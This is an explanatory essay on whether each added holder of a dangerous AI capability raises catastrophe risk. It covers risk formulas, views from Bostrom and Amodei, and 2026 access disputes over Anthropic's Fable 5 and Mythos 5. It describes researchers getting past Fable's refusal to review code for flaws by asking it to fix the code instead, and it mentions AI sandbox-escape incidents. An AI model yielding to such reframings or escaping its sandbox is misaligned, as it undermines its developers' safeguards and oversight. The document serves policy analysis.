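# Weakest-link reasoning about AI misuse: does each additional holder of a dangerous capability raise the risk?

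## What the weakest-link argument says

The weakest-link argument is about who should be able to use dangerous AI capabilities. Its central claim is that a capability is only as safe as the least trustworthy person or organisation able to use it, so each additional holder raises the chance that somebody causes a disaster. People make the argument mainly about breaking into computer systems and building biological weapons.

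Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds flaws in software and can turn them into working attacks. The developer can give the model to 50 partners who run important software, to 5,000 users whose identity and work it has checked, or to everyone. Most of the world's software goes unscanned if only the 50 partners have the model, but if everyone has it, some people will scan software for flaws they can attack.

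Companies faced versions of this choice several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme named Project Glasswing. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need similar tools. OpenAI planned wider access sooner. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a programme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, though only a limited set would get its most permissive model. When OpenAI introduced a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, it went back to starting with a small group of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid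 growing alarm*. By OpenAI's account, researchers had used the model to write working exploits (methods of breaking in through a flaw) for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Defenders can use these results to plan repairs, but an attacker could use the exploits as they are.

### The argument in steps

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner lays out a common form of the argument in five steps. First, AI is getting better at coding and science. Second, at some point that could make massively harmful attacks much easier. Third, there are enough bad actors in the world that some will try. Fourth, society cannot reliably stop them, and even one attack could be catastrophic. Fifth, the only remedy is therefore to keep such models from spreading. Toner cites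 a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as an unusually clear statement of this position.

Her version counts bad actors in the world at large. A claim about *each additional holder* takes a little more, and with the missing piece put in, the argument runs like this:

1. Some AI capabilities make it much easier for a person or small group to cause a catastrophe.
2. Every holder of such a capability has some chance, however small, of using it that way within a given year.
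3. Society cannot reliably stop a holder who tries.
4. One success is enough to bring about the catastrophe, and the good conduct of all the other holders does not undo it.

Conclusion: each additional holder raises the probability of at least one catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that every holder poses some risk. This includes the hospital's security team as well as the terrorist, because the team could hire someone who would misuse the capability. If some holders posed no risk, adding them would not raise the overall risk.

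Advocates usually go on to recommend limiting the capability to as few holders as possible. This recommendation depends on more than the conclusion that additional holders raise the risk. It also depends on what the excluded holders would have done with the capability, and on whether anyone can exclude them. Toner finds the first four of her steps "basically right" but rejects the fifth, because she expects a serious attempt at lasting restriction to be both ineffective and damaging to freedom.

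### Two readings of the chain

The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link can stand for two different calculations.

On the minimum reading, only the worst holder matters. This is the sense the phrase has in economics, where Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used it to classify public goods, meaning goods such as flood defence that benefit a whole community whether or not each member has paid. Economists had traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members put in. Hirshleifer described that as one rule among several:

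- **Summation.** The community gets the total of all contributions. Donations towards a new roof for the village hall work this way, and one stingy neighbour makes little difference.
- **Weakest-link.** The community gets the smallest contribution. If each household along a river maintains its own stretch of the flood bank, the water comes over at the lowest stretch, however high the others have built.
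- **Best-shot.** The community gets the largest contribution. When a street turns out to search for a lost dog, one successful searcher is enough.

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three rules to the reliability of computer systems, and his results show that the minimum reading gives the argument about access little support. Under the weakest-link rule, adding identical participants doesn't change reliability. Reliability falls as the group grows only when participants differ, because a newcomer may then be worse than everyone already in the group. Applied to the developer's choice, this would mean that going from 50 partners to 5,000 equally trustworthy ones adds no risk, and that once one thoroughly bad holder has the model, giving it to everybody else adds none either, neither of which advocates of restriction believe.

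Hirshleifer found that people's tendency to contribute too little is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation. This finding also does not carry over to the cases that matter here, because everyone in his model wants the good in question. Even the household with the low flood bank would rather stay dry, whereas a holder who means to cause a catastrophe wants the protection to fail.

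The other reading comes from engineering. In a shared house where every housemate has a key, each additional housemate is one more person who might leave the door unlocked, even if the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a series system. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines it as a system in which the failure of any one unit makes the whole system fail.

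To put this reading into symbols, number the holders from 1 to n. Let p₁ be the per-holder risk of the first holder, that is, the probability that this holder causes the harm within a stated period such as a year, and so on up to pₙ for the last. The first holder then gets through the year without causing the harm with probability 1 − p₁. If the holders fail independently, so that one holder's failure leaves the others' chances unchanged, the probability that all of them get through is the product of these terms. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability P that at least one holder causes the harm:

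P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

The two readings give different answers even for very small systems. An example in ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* has three components in series with reliabilities of 99.5%, 98.7% and 97.3%. The system's reliability is the product of these, about 95.6%, which is lower than that of its worst component. The same page also repeats the proverb about the weakest link, which shows how easily the two ideas are confused. The contrast with Varian's result is even clearer when the links are identical. In a textbook exercise from Open Oregon, ten links that each fail 0.2% of the time make a roller chain that fails about 2% of the time.

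The argument about access depends on this series reading, in which any one holder can cause the disaster. If P is the risk with the present holders and someone with per-holder risk p joins them, the overall risk rises by p(1 − P). This increase is above zero unless the newcomer poses no risk or the disaster is already certain, so a newcomer adds risk even if they are no worse than the present holders. The least trustworthy holder still contributes the most risk, as the proverb suggests, but "weakest link" is strictly a misleading name because the other holders can also cause the disaster.

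### At least one disaster, or expected harm

P is the probability that a disaster happens at all. It carries no information about how bad the disaster would be, or about whether there would be one or twenty. For that, one needs the expected harm, which is each holder's risk multiplied by the damage that holder would do, added up over all holders:

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + ... + pₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the average damage if the first holder causes the harm, and so on.

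While the risks are tiny and the damage is the same for every holder, P and E rise roughly in proportion. With many holders, P levels off because it cannot exceed 1, while E keeps growing. P and E can also move in opposite directions. Suppose wide access to a flaw-finding model doubles the number of successful break-ins, but also lets defenders repair so much software that the average break-in does a tenth of the damage. The probability of at least one break-in would rise, while expected harm would fall to a fifth of its previous level.

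Which of the two should guide a decision depends on the harm. For an engineered pandemic that could kill millions, the probability of a first one is almost all that matters. Harm from online fraud is additive, meaning that it grows with the number of misuses and no single one determines the total, so asking whether at least one fraud will occur is pointless. Software attacks fall in between. Most do limited damage, but Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people.

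### What counts as misuse

The per-holder risk in the formula is a risk of deliberate misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), separates the ways AI can cause severe harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent and instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. A fourth area, structural risks, covers harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault. The paper warns that real cases will often mix these.

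The distinction matters for counting holders. Vetting users can lower the risk of misuse because misuse begins with the user. It does much less about a system that acts outside its instructions, which can happen to even the most trustworthy holder. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, refers to "a summer of sandbox escaping hacks", a sandbox being a closed environment for testing. Those incidents involved systems acting outside their instructions, so they are poor evidence about how many people would misuse a model. Toner likewise limits her case to misuse and says she is far less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

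The DeepMind definition is too narrow for this question because it requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. That leaves out a developer, or a government directing one, that sets out to do harm with its own model. Developers and their staff are holders too, as Shah and colleagues in effect concede when they recommend limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority. So even a model that nobody outside the company has used already has holders.

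### What counts as a holder

Three forms of access matter here, and they differ in what the user ends up holding.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern such models, warns that nobody can contain them after release and that others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards. Anyone with suitable hardware and enough skill is then a potential holder of the model's capabilities.

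Safeguarded access means using a model through its developer's service. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters the traffic and monitors for abuse. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, because the skills that let a security team find and fix a flaw would also help an attacker exploit it.

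Selected access gives vetted users capabilities that the public version withholds. Companies often call this trusted access, and by June Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading developers as converging on it. Anthropic's scheme now has three tiers, which cover defensive work, authorised simulated attacks, and testing of high-risk systems such as power grids.

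Anthropic's test of its own model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much the form of access can change what a user can do with the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the defensive tier, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Ten challenges are not many, and the results for ordinary users don't prove that a determined attacker couldn't get past the safeguards. Still, the n in the formula should count people who can actually use the dangerous capability, not everyone with an account, so for safeguarded access it depends on how well the safeguards work.

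### Where the views part

There are four views on what to do. Supporters of the weakest-link argument want as few holders of a dangerous capability as possible. Supporters of wide access want the capability in general use, and supporters of selected access want vetted users, especially defenders, to have it. A fourth group, which includes Toner, expects any dangerous capability to spread eventually, and would delay the spread and use the time to prepare. The four groups disagree about how risk depends on the number of holders, how many people would attempt an attack and succeed, whether access helps defenders more than attackers, and whether anyone can restrict access for long.

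## The case that every additional holder adds risk

The argument for restriction is older than the AI models it now concerns. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) compared nuclear weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear bomb had required rare raw materials and secret information, and even chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale operations. Joy expected the newer technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

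The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act, or even one person's mistake, could kill everyone.

### People who are both willing and able

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that discovered this first could shut down physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some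 and want the rest back. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain some who do. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he doesn't offer a measurement to support this figure.

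These people are dangerous only if they also have the means. A technology could therefore stay harmless for decades while only a few hundred specialists can use it, then become disastrous once everyone can, even if what people want doesn't change.

A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work to succeed. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the result were one bulky nuclear device. If it were a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, because one successful group would be enough to destroy it.

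Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology is waiting to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive with guns, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already heading towards easy nukes, but it doesn't address Bostrom's conditional claim about what would happen *if* a technology gave individuals that power.

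### Separating ability from discipline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI could be a technology of this kind. He had been warning about AI-assisted biological weapons for years (Fortune, 2026), but his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is unusually clear about why the danger would be new. He starts by observing that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two rarely go together. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may have the motive but can't build the weapon.

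Amodei names three exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent mail bombs for years before the FBI caught him. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to lack of ability. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo had tried to produce Ebola.

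He fears that an AI model could supply the missing skill by coaching an average person through weeks or months of laboratory work, much as technical support talks someone through fixing a computer. The loner would then have the virologist's ability but still lack the virologist's temperament.

Suppose that in a country of ten million people, 1,000 have the skill to make a biological weapon and 100 would like to use one. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If skilled people are less likely than others to have the motive, as Amodei believes, the number is lower. If everyone gained the skill, the number would rise to 100.

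That is the extreme case, and Amodei makes a weaker claim about the models that existed when he wrote. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. By January he believed that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a non-biology science degree through the whole process. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and a very small chance of success is still small after it triples.

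Some sceptics had said that all the necessary information was already on Google. Amodei replies that published sources leave out key steps and much practical know-how. Others point out that society could block biological weapons by other means, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. He supports such a rule but notes that the United States doesn't have one, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

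Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and motive rarely go together. He answers that attacks have been hard to carry out, so the people who managed one had to be capable. He thinks their education is therefore weak evidence of how many less capable people would attack if it were easy, and he points to school shootings, which take little skill.

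The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon might not want to. A germ may infect the attacker, it's hard to aim at particular victims, and most disturbed people could get bored or fail during the months of careful work. Amodei accepts this and would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers a lack of motive flimsy protection, because motives change, some terrorists are patient, and even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

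That last step is the weakest-link argument that, even if nearly everyone is harmless, someone who isn't will eventually appear given enough people or enough years.

### The numbers with equal holders

How many people are enough? If all n holders pose the same risk p and act independently, the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.0001, each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Nobody has measured p, and this value only illustrates how the formula behaves.

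| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Expected number of catastrophes in a year | Chance added by one more holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.0099% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.0090% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.0037% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 | less than 0.000001% |

At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. A hundred holders pose very nearly a hundred times the risk of one. Adding up their individual risks double-counts the years in which two of them cause a catastrophe, but such years are so unlikely that the error is tiny.

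With 10,000 holders, adding up the individual risks gives a large error. The sum is 100%, but about 37% of years would pass without a catastrophe, because some years would have two or three. Beyond this point P flattens out. In all these cases, P ≈ 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of catastrophes.

Of course, the flattening is no comfort. One more holder adds little to P among 100,000 only because a catastrophe is already almost certain.

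Risk accumulates over years as it does over holders. Over t years, the exponent n becomes n × t, provided the risks stay constant. A hundred holders pose a risk of 1% in one year, 9.5% over ten years and 63% over a century. Giving a capability to 1,000 people for a year therefore carries the same risk as giving it to 100 people for ten years. For this reason, a first year without an incident doesn't reassure supporters of restriction. Amodei reasons this way when he expects a serious risk of a major attack once the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

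The total risk also depends on p. If AI triples each holder's chance of success, p triples, and while the total risk is small, this has almost the same effect as tripling the number of holders. If p is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, it takes a million holders for the total risk to reach 63%. How much one more holder matters therefore depends on how many people would attempt an attack and succeed.

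### Why partial restriction may achieve little

Bostrom's work suggests that modest restriction may not help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk from a technology like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Halving the number of people with access should have a similar effect, since either change halves the number who are both willing and able.

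Bostrom argues that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One user might be able to kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be one, thousands, or anything in between. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 10% of the range if the uncertainty spans three factors of ten and 5% if it spans six.

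The formula with equal holders seems to give a different answer because the effect of halving access depends on how many holders there are. Going from 1,000 holders to 500 nearly halves the annual risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%, but going from 100,000 to 50,000 cuts it only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Bostrom's scenario is like the second case, since the whole world has access and thousands of people are ready to attack. A developer choosing its early users is closer to the first. Restriction therefore helps most while there are few holders, and once a capability has spread widely, it has to exclude nearly everyone to make much difference.

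### Models from biotechnology

Several researchers applied this arithmetic to biotechnology before anyone applied it to AI. In 2019, the physician John Sotos used it to estimate how long a technological civilisation can expect to last. His model has two parameters, one for how lethal the civilisation's biotechnology is to its own population and one for its psychology and social conditions. He showed that the expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by their product.

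The corresponding limit for the equal holders above is 1/(np). With 1,000 holders and p at 0.0001, the expected wait for the first catastrophe is just under ten years. Sotos set his biotechnology parameter with data from PubMed, a database of medical research, and got a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. He also calculated that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 times the median, because the number of survivors would have halved 80 times.

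These results assume that the parameters stay constant. In Sotos's model, people don't learn from near misses or build better defences over time. Data on who publishes research is also a rough guide to who could end civilisation.

Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) goes further. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humans have found so little evidence of alien civilisations when Earth doesn't seem to be special. Cooper's answer is that the computers a species needs to build rockets also let it work out its own genetic chemistry, and soon afterwards some individual designs a pathogen that kills everybody. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2022), in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, suggests a similar explanation. He argues that methods of attack develop faster than methods of defence, until a small group can destroy the species: "The six-sigma guy can ruin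 it for everyone." (A six-sigma person is an extreme outlier.)

The lack of signals from other civilisations is hard to treat as evidence about terrorists, because life may be rare or civilisations may be too far apart to notice each other. These models show what follows if p is above zero and never falls, but they can't establish the value of p.

Laboratory accidents make a better test case, because laboratories can be counted and accidents leave records. Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, counted 42 laboratories working with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and assumed that each had a 0.3% chance of letting a pathogen escape in a given year. At that rate, a single laboratory would take about 536 years to reach an 80% chance of at least one escape, while all 42 together would take less than 13 years. According to HuffPost's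 *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, the Nobel laureate Paul Berg cited their article in a *Science* editorial to support his view that accidental release remained a serious concern.

A pathogen can escape a lab without anyone intending harm. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, describes workers who catch an infection, fail to notice or report it, and carry it out of the building.

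The estimate depends heavily on how many laboratories are counted. In a 2019 manuscript, Klotz searched for a narrower class of experiments, such as making deadly bird flu viruses spread through the air between mammals. He found 17 publications from 14 research organisations between 2012 and late 2018. If each of the 14 posed the same 0.3% annual risk, the chance of at least one escape would be about 4% a year, compared with about 12% for the 42 laboratories. An escape would not necessarily start a pandemic, so neither figure is the probability of a global disaster.

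The laboratory calculation gives good support to one part of the argument about AI access, namely that trustworthy organisations with strict rules can together pose a considerable risk if there are enough of them. It doesn't help estimate how many people would misuse a model on purpose, because carelessness in a laboratory is far more common than a wish to start a pandemic.

### Harm from people who mean well

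A group can also cause harm when every member is careful and wants the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects them all. Suppose a group of scientists has accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the most optimistic scientist decides for the whole group.

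In their model, each person wants to act only if the action's true value to everyone is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each person relies on an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action would do harm, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person wrongly judges the action to be good if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

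The formula for equal holders applies here too, except that p now stands for the chance of an honest mistake. The errors aren't biased towards optimism, but people who are too pessimistic don't stop anyone else from acting.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several real examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits because he thought they could do little harm and would remind him of home. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

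The decision to publish a model's weights has the same structure. If five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability and four keep their weights private, the fifth can still make the capability available to everyone by publishing its own. That developer may believe that openness will do more good than harm.

Checking people's intentions can help against misuse but not against the unilateralist's curse, which arises among people whose intentions are already good. In the model of the curse, people are less likely to take a worse action because they would have to misjudge it by more. If the true value is −3 instead of −1, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead drops from 58% to under 1%. But someone who wants to kill as many people as possible is more attracted to more harmful actions. The curse is therefore mainly a problem with actions that are moderately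 harmful or hard to judge, and the case against giving people access to catastrophic weapons has to depend mostly on malice and accidents.

The remedy is different as well. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so. They might share their reasoning first, or require a larger expected benefit. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate of the benefit is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it's above 1. This could work for scientists or AI developers who share a goal, but a terrorist has no reason to follow it.

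The reasoning behind the curse can also count against restriction. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can *block* an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. If each of several regulators or companies could veto a useful release, the model would predict too few releases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The model explains why people will act alone too often when the action is bad, but it can't show how often people acting alone have turned out to be wrong.

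### What supporters of restriction propose

The people who make this argument agree much more about the danger than about what to do. Joy favoured what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up whole areas of technology. In the formula, he wanted n to be zero. Amodei admires Joy's essay but rejects relinquishment because he thinks stopping AI is impossible. If one company doesn't build powerful AI, he expects others to do so nearly as fast.

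Bostrom also thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic, and would rather slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that no one else would need a synthesis machine. He would also screen applicants for jobs in the most sensitive laboratories, though he expects screening to help mainly in the first few years, while a technology is still hard to use. He describes censorship as a stopgap at best.

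Bostrom thinks only very extensive policing would be enough for a technology as easy to make as his imagined bomb. He describes a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He says almost nothing about its dangers because he thinks people already know them well, and he doesn't present the paper as a case for building it. Still, his example shows that the argument can lead to extreme measures once attempts to restrict the technology have failed.

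The proposal closest to AI policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which Toner used as her example of the restrictive view. It recommends nonproliferation, modeled on controls on nuclear material, alongside deterrence between rival states and economic competition. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from obtaining them. Developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models they offer to the public. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, not to confine those capabilities to a single holder, since the plan assumes that several states will go on developing powerful AI.

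A government has stepped in at this stage before. When researchers made bird flu contagious through the air, the United States withheld funding for such work while it deliberated (Klotz, 2015, *Danger of Potential-Pandemic-Pathogen Research Enterprises*).

Amodei's proposals would let millions of people use powerful models. He wants developers to train their models to refuse help with biological weapons, and to add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. These measures reduce the number of people who hold the dangerous capability without reducing the number of customers. He wants the law to start by requiring developers to be open about risks, and to become stricter as the evidence becomes clearer. He also supports work on vaccines and air purification, but he expects defence against germs to lag behind attack, because a germ spreads by itself while people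 have to organise a response.

This approach is difficult because every developer has to take part. Amodei reports that classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. Someone blocked by one company's safeguards can then go to that competitor. He concludes that voluntary action by companies probably won't be enough and that governments may have to act.

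Amodei also worries about governments and other powerful organisations using AI to seize power, even more than about individuals using it to kill. He would watch the many small actors for mass killing, since a weak attacker can succeed where defence is hard. To guard against a seizure of power, he would instead watch the few strongest actors and those closest to AI, who would still have the capability under a policy of restriction.

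## The case for wide access

Restricting access leaves a dangerous capability with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. Supporters of wide access doubt that this is safer. They argue that far more people want to defend computer systems than to attack them, that skilled attackers already have similar tools, and that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. They also argue that a handful of providers can fail or abuse their position.

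Supporters of wide access can accept that every new holder poses some risk. They argue that expected harm can still fall, because the good that most new holders do can outweigh the damage done by a few, even if the chance of at least one attack rises. Most of their examples come from computer security, where attacks are common and usually limited. The case is much harder to make for biological weapons.

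### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute became concrete in June 2026, when the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

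According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The code was open-source software containing flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Fable identified several of them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

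On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Lutnick's department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, recorded the first error at 9:59 that evening, Washington time (Willison, 2026).

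The government only partly explained its order. In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, claimed that officials had told Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and that he refused.

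In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. It later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the one exploit, and all of them did. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

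The dispute was therefore about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether the department had held every model to the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office).

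Anthropic was testing its own defence, but its results suggest that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government's better argument concerned what someone might discover next. Fable ran on the same underlying model as Mythos, and Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a way past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. A foreign intelligence service that found one first would have no reason to report it.

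### The security professionals' letter

Two days after the order, security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security start-up Corridor, organised the letter. It had over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

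*U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) names Bruce Schneier as one of the signers. Schneier had warned that a single extreme individual could ruin things for everyone. His signing is consistent with that warning if the signers were right that the order kept nothing important from such a person.

They mainly argued that defenders were racing adversaries who also had capable models. AI had made flaws easy to find, and the order took the best models away from the people repairing them. Stamos explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that any model able to write secure code must also be able to spot insecure code. A "proof of concept", the kind of code Fable had produced, can help an attacker break in, but it also helps a security team understand what to repair. Mythos could search a huge program for hours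 and then build complete working attacks, but Amazon had not claimed to get Fable to do this.

The security professionals did not all agree. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, cofounder of the security start-up Embroidery, who thought the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even without the order.

Korman has a point. If other models could do the same work, losing Fable hardly hindered either attackers or defenders. Stamos could answer that Fable looked very promising for other defensive work, such as automating the detection of attacks. That may be true, but the public had used Fable for only three days before the shutdown, too little time to find out.

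On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

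There is no known measurement of how much the suspension harmed defenders, or of whether it prevented any attacks.

### The open-weights letter

Fable's users could use it only through a service that its developer could switch off. In July, a much larger group defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released one, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American models, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether to restrict such models. Twenty-five companies signed Microsoft's open letter against restriction, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July.

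The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by 2 August, with Anthropic still absent.

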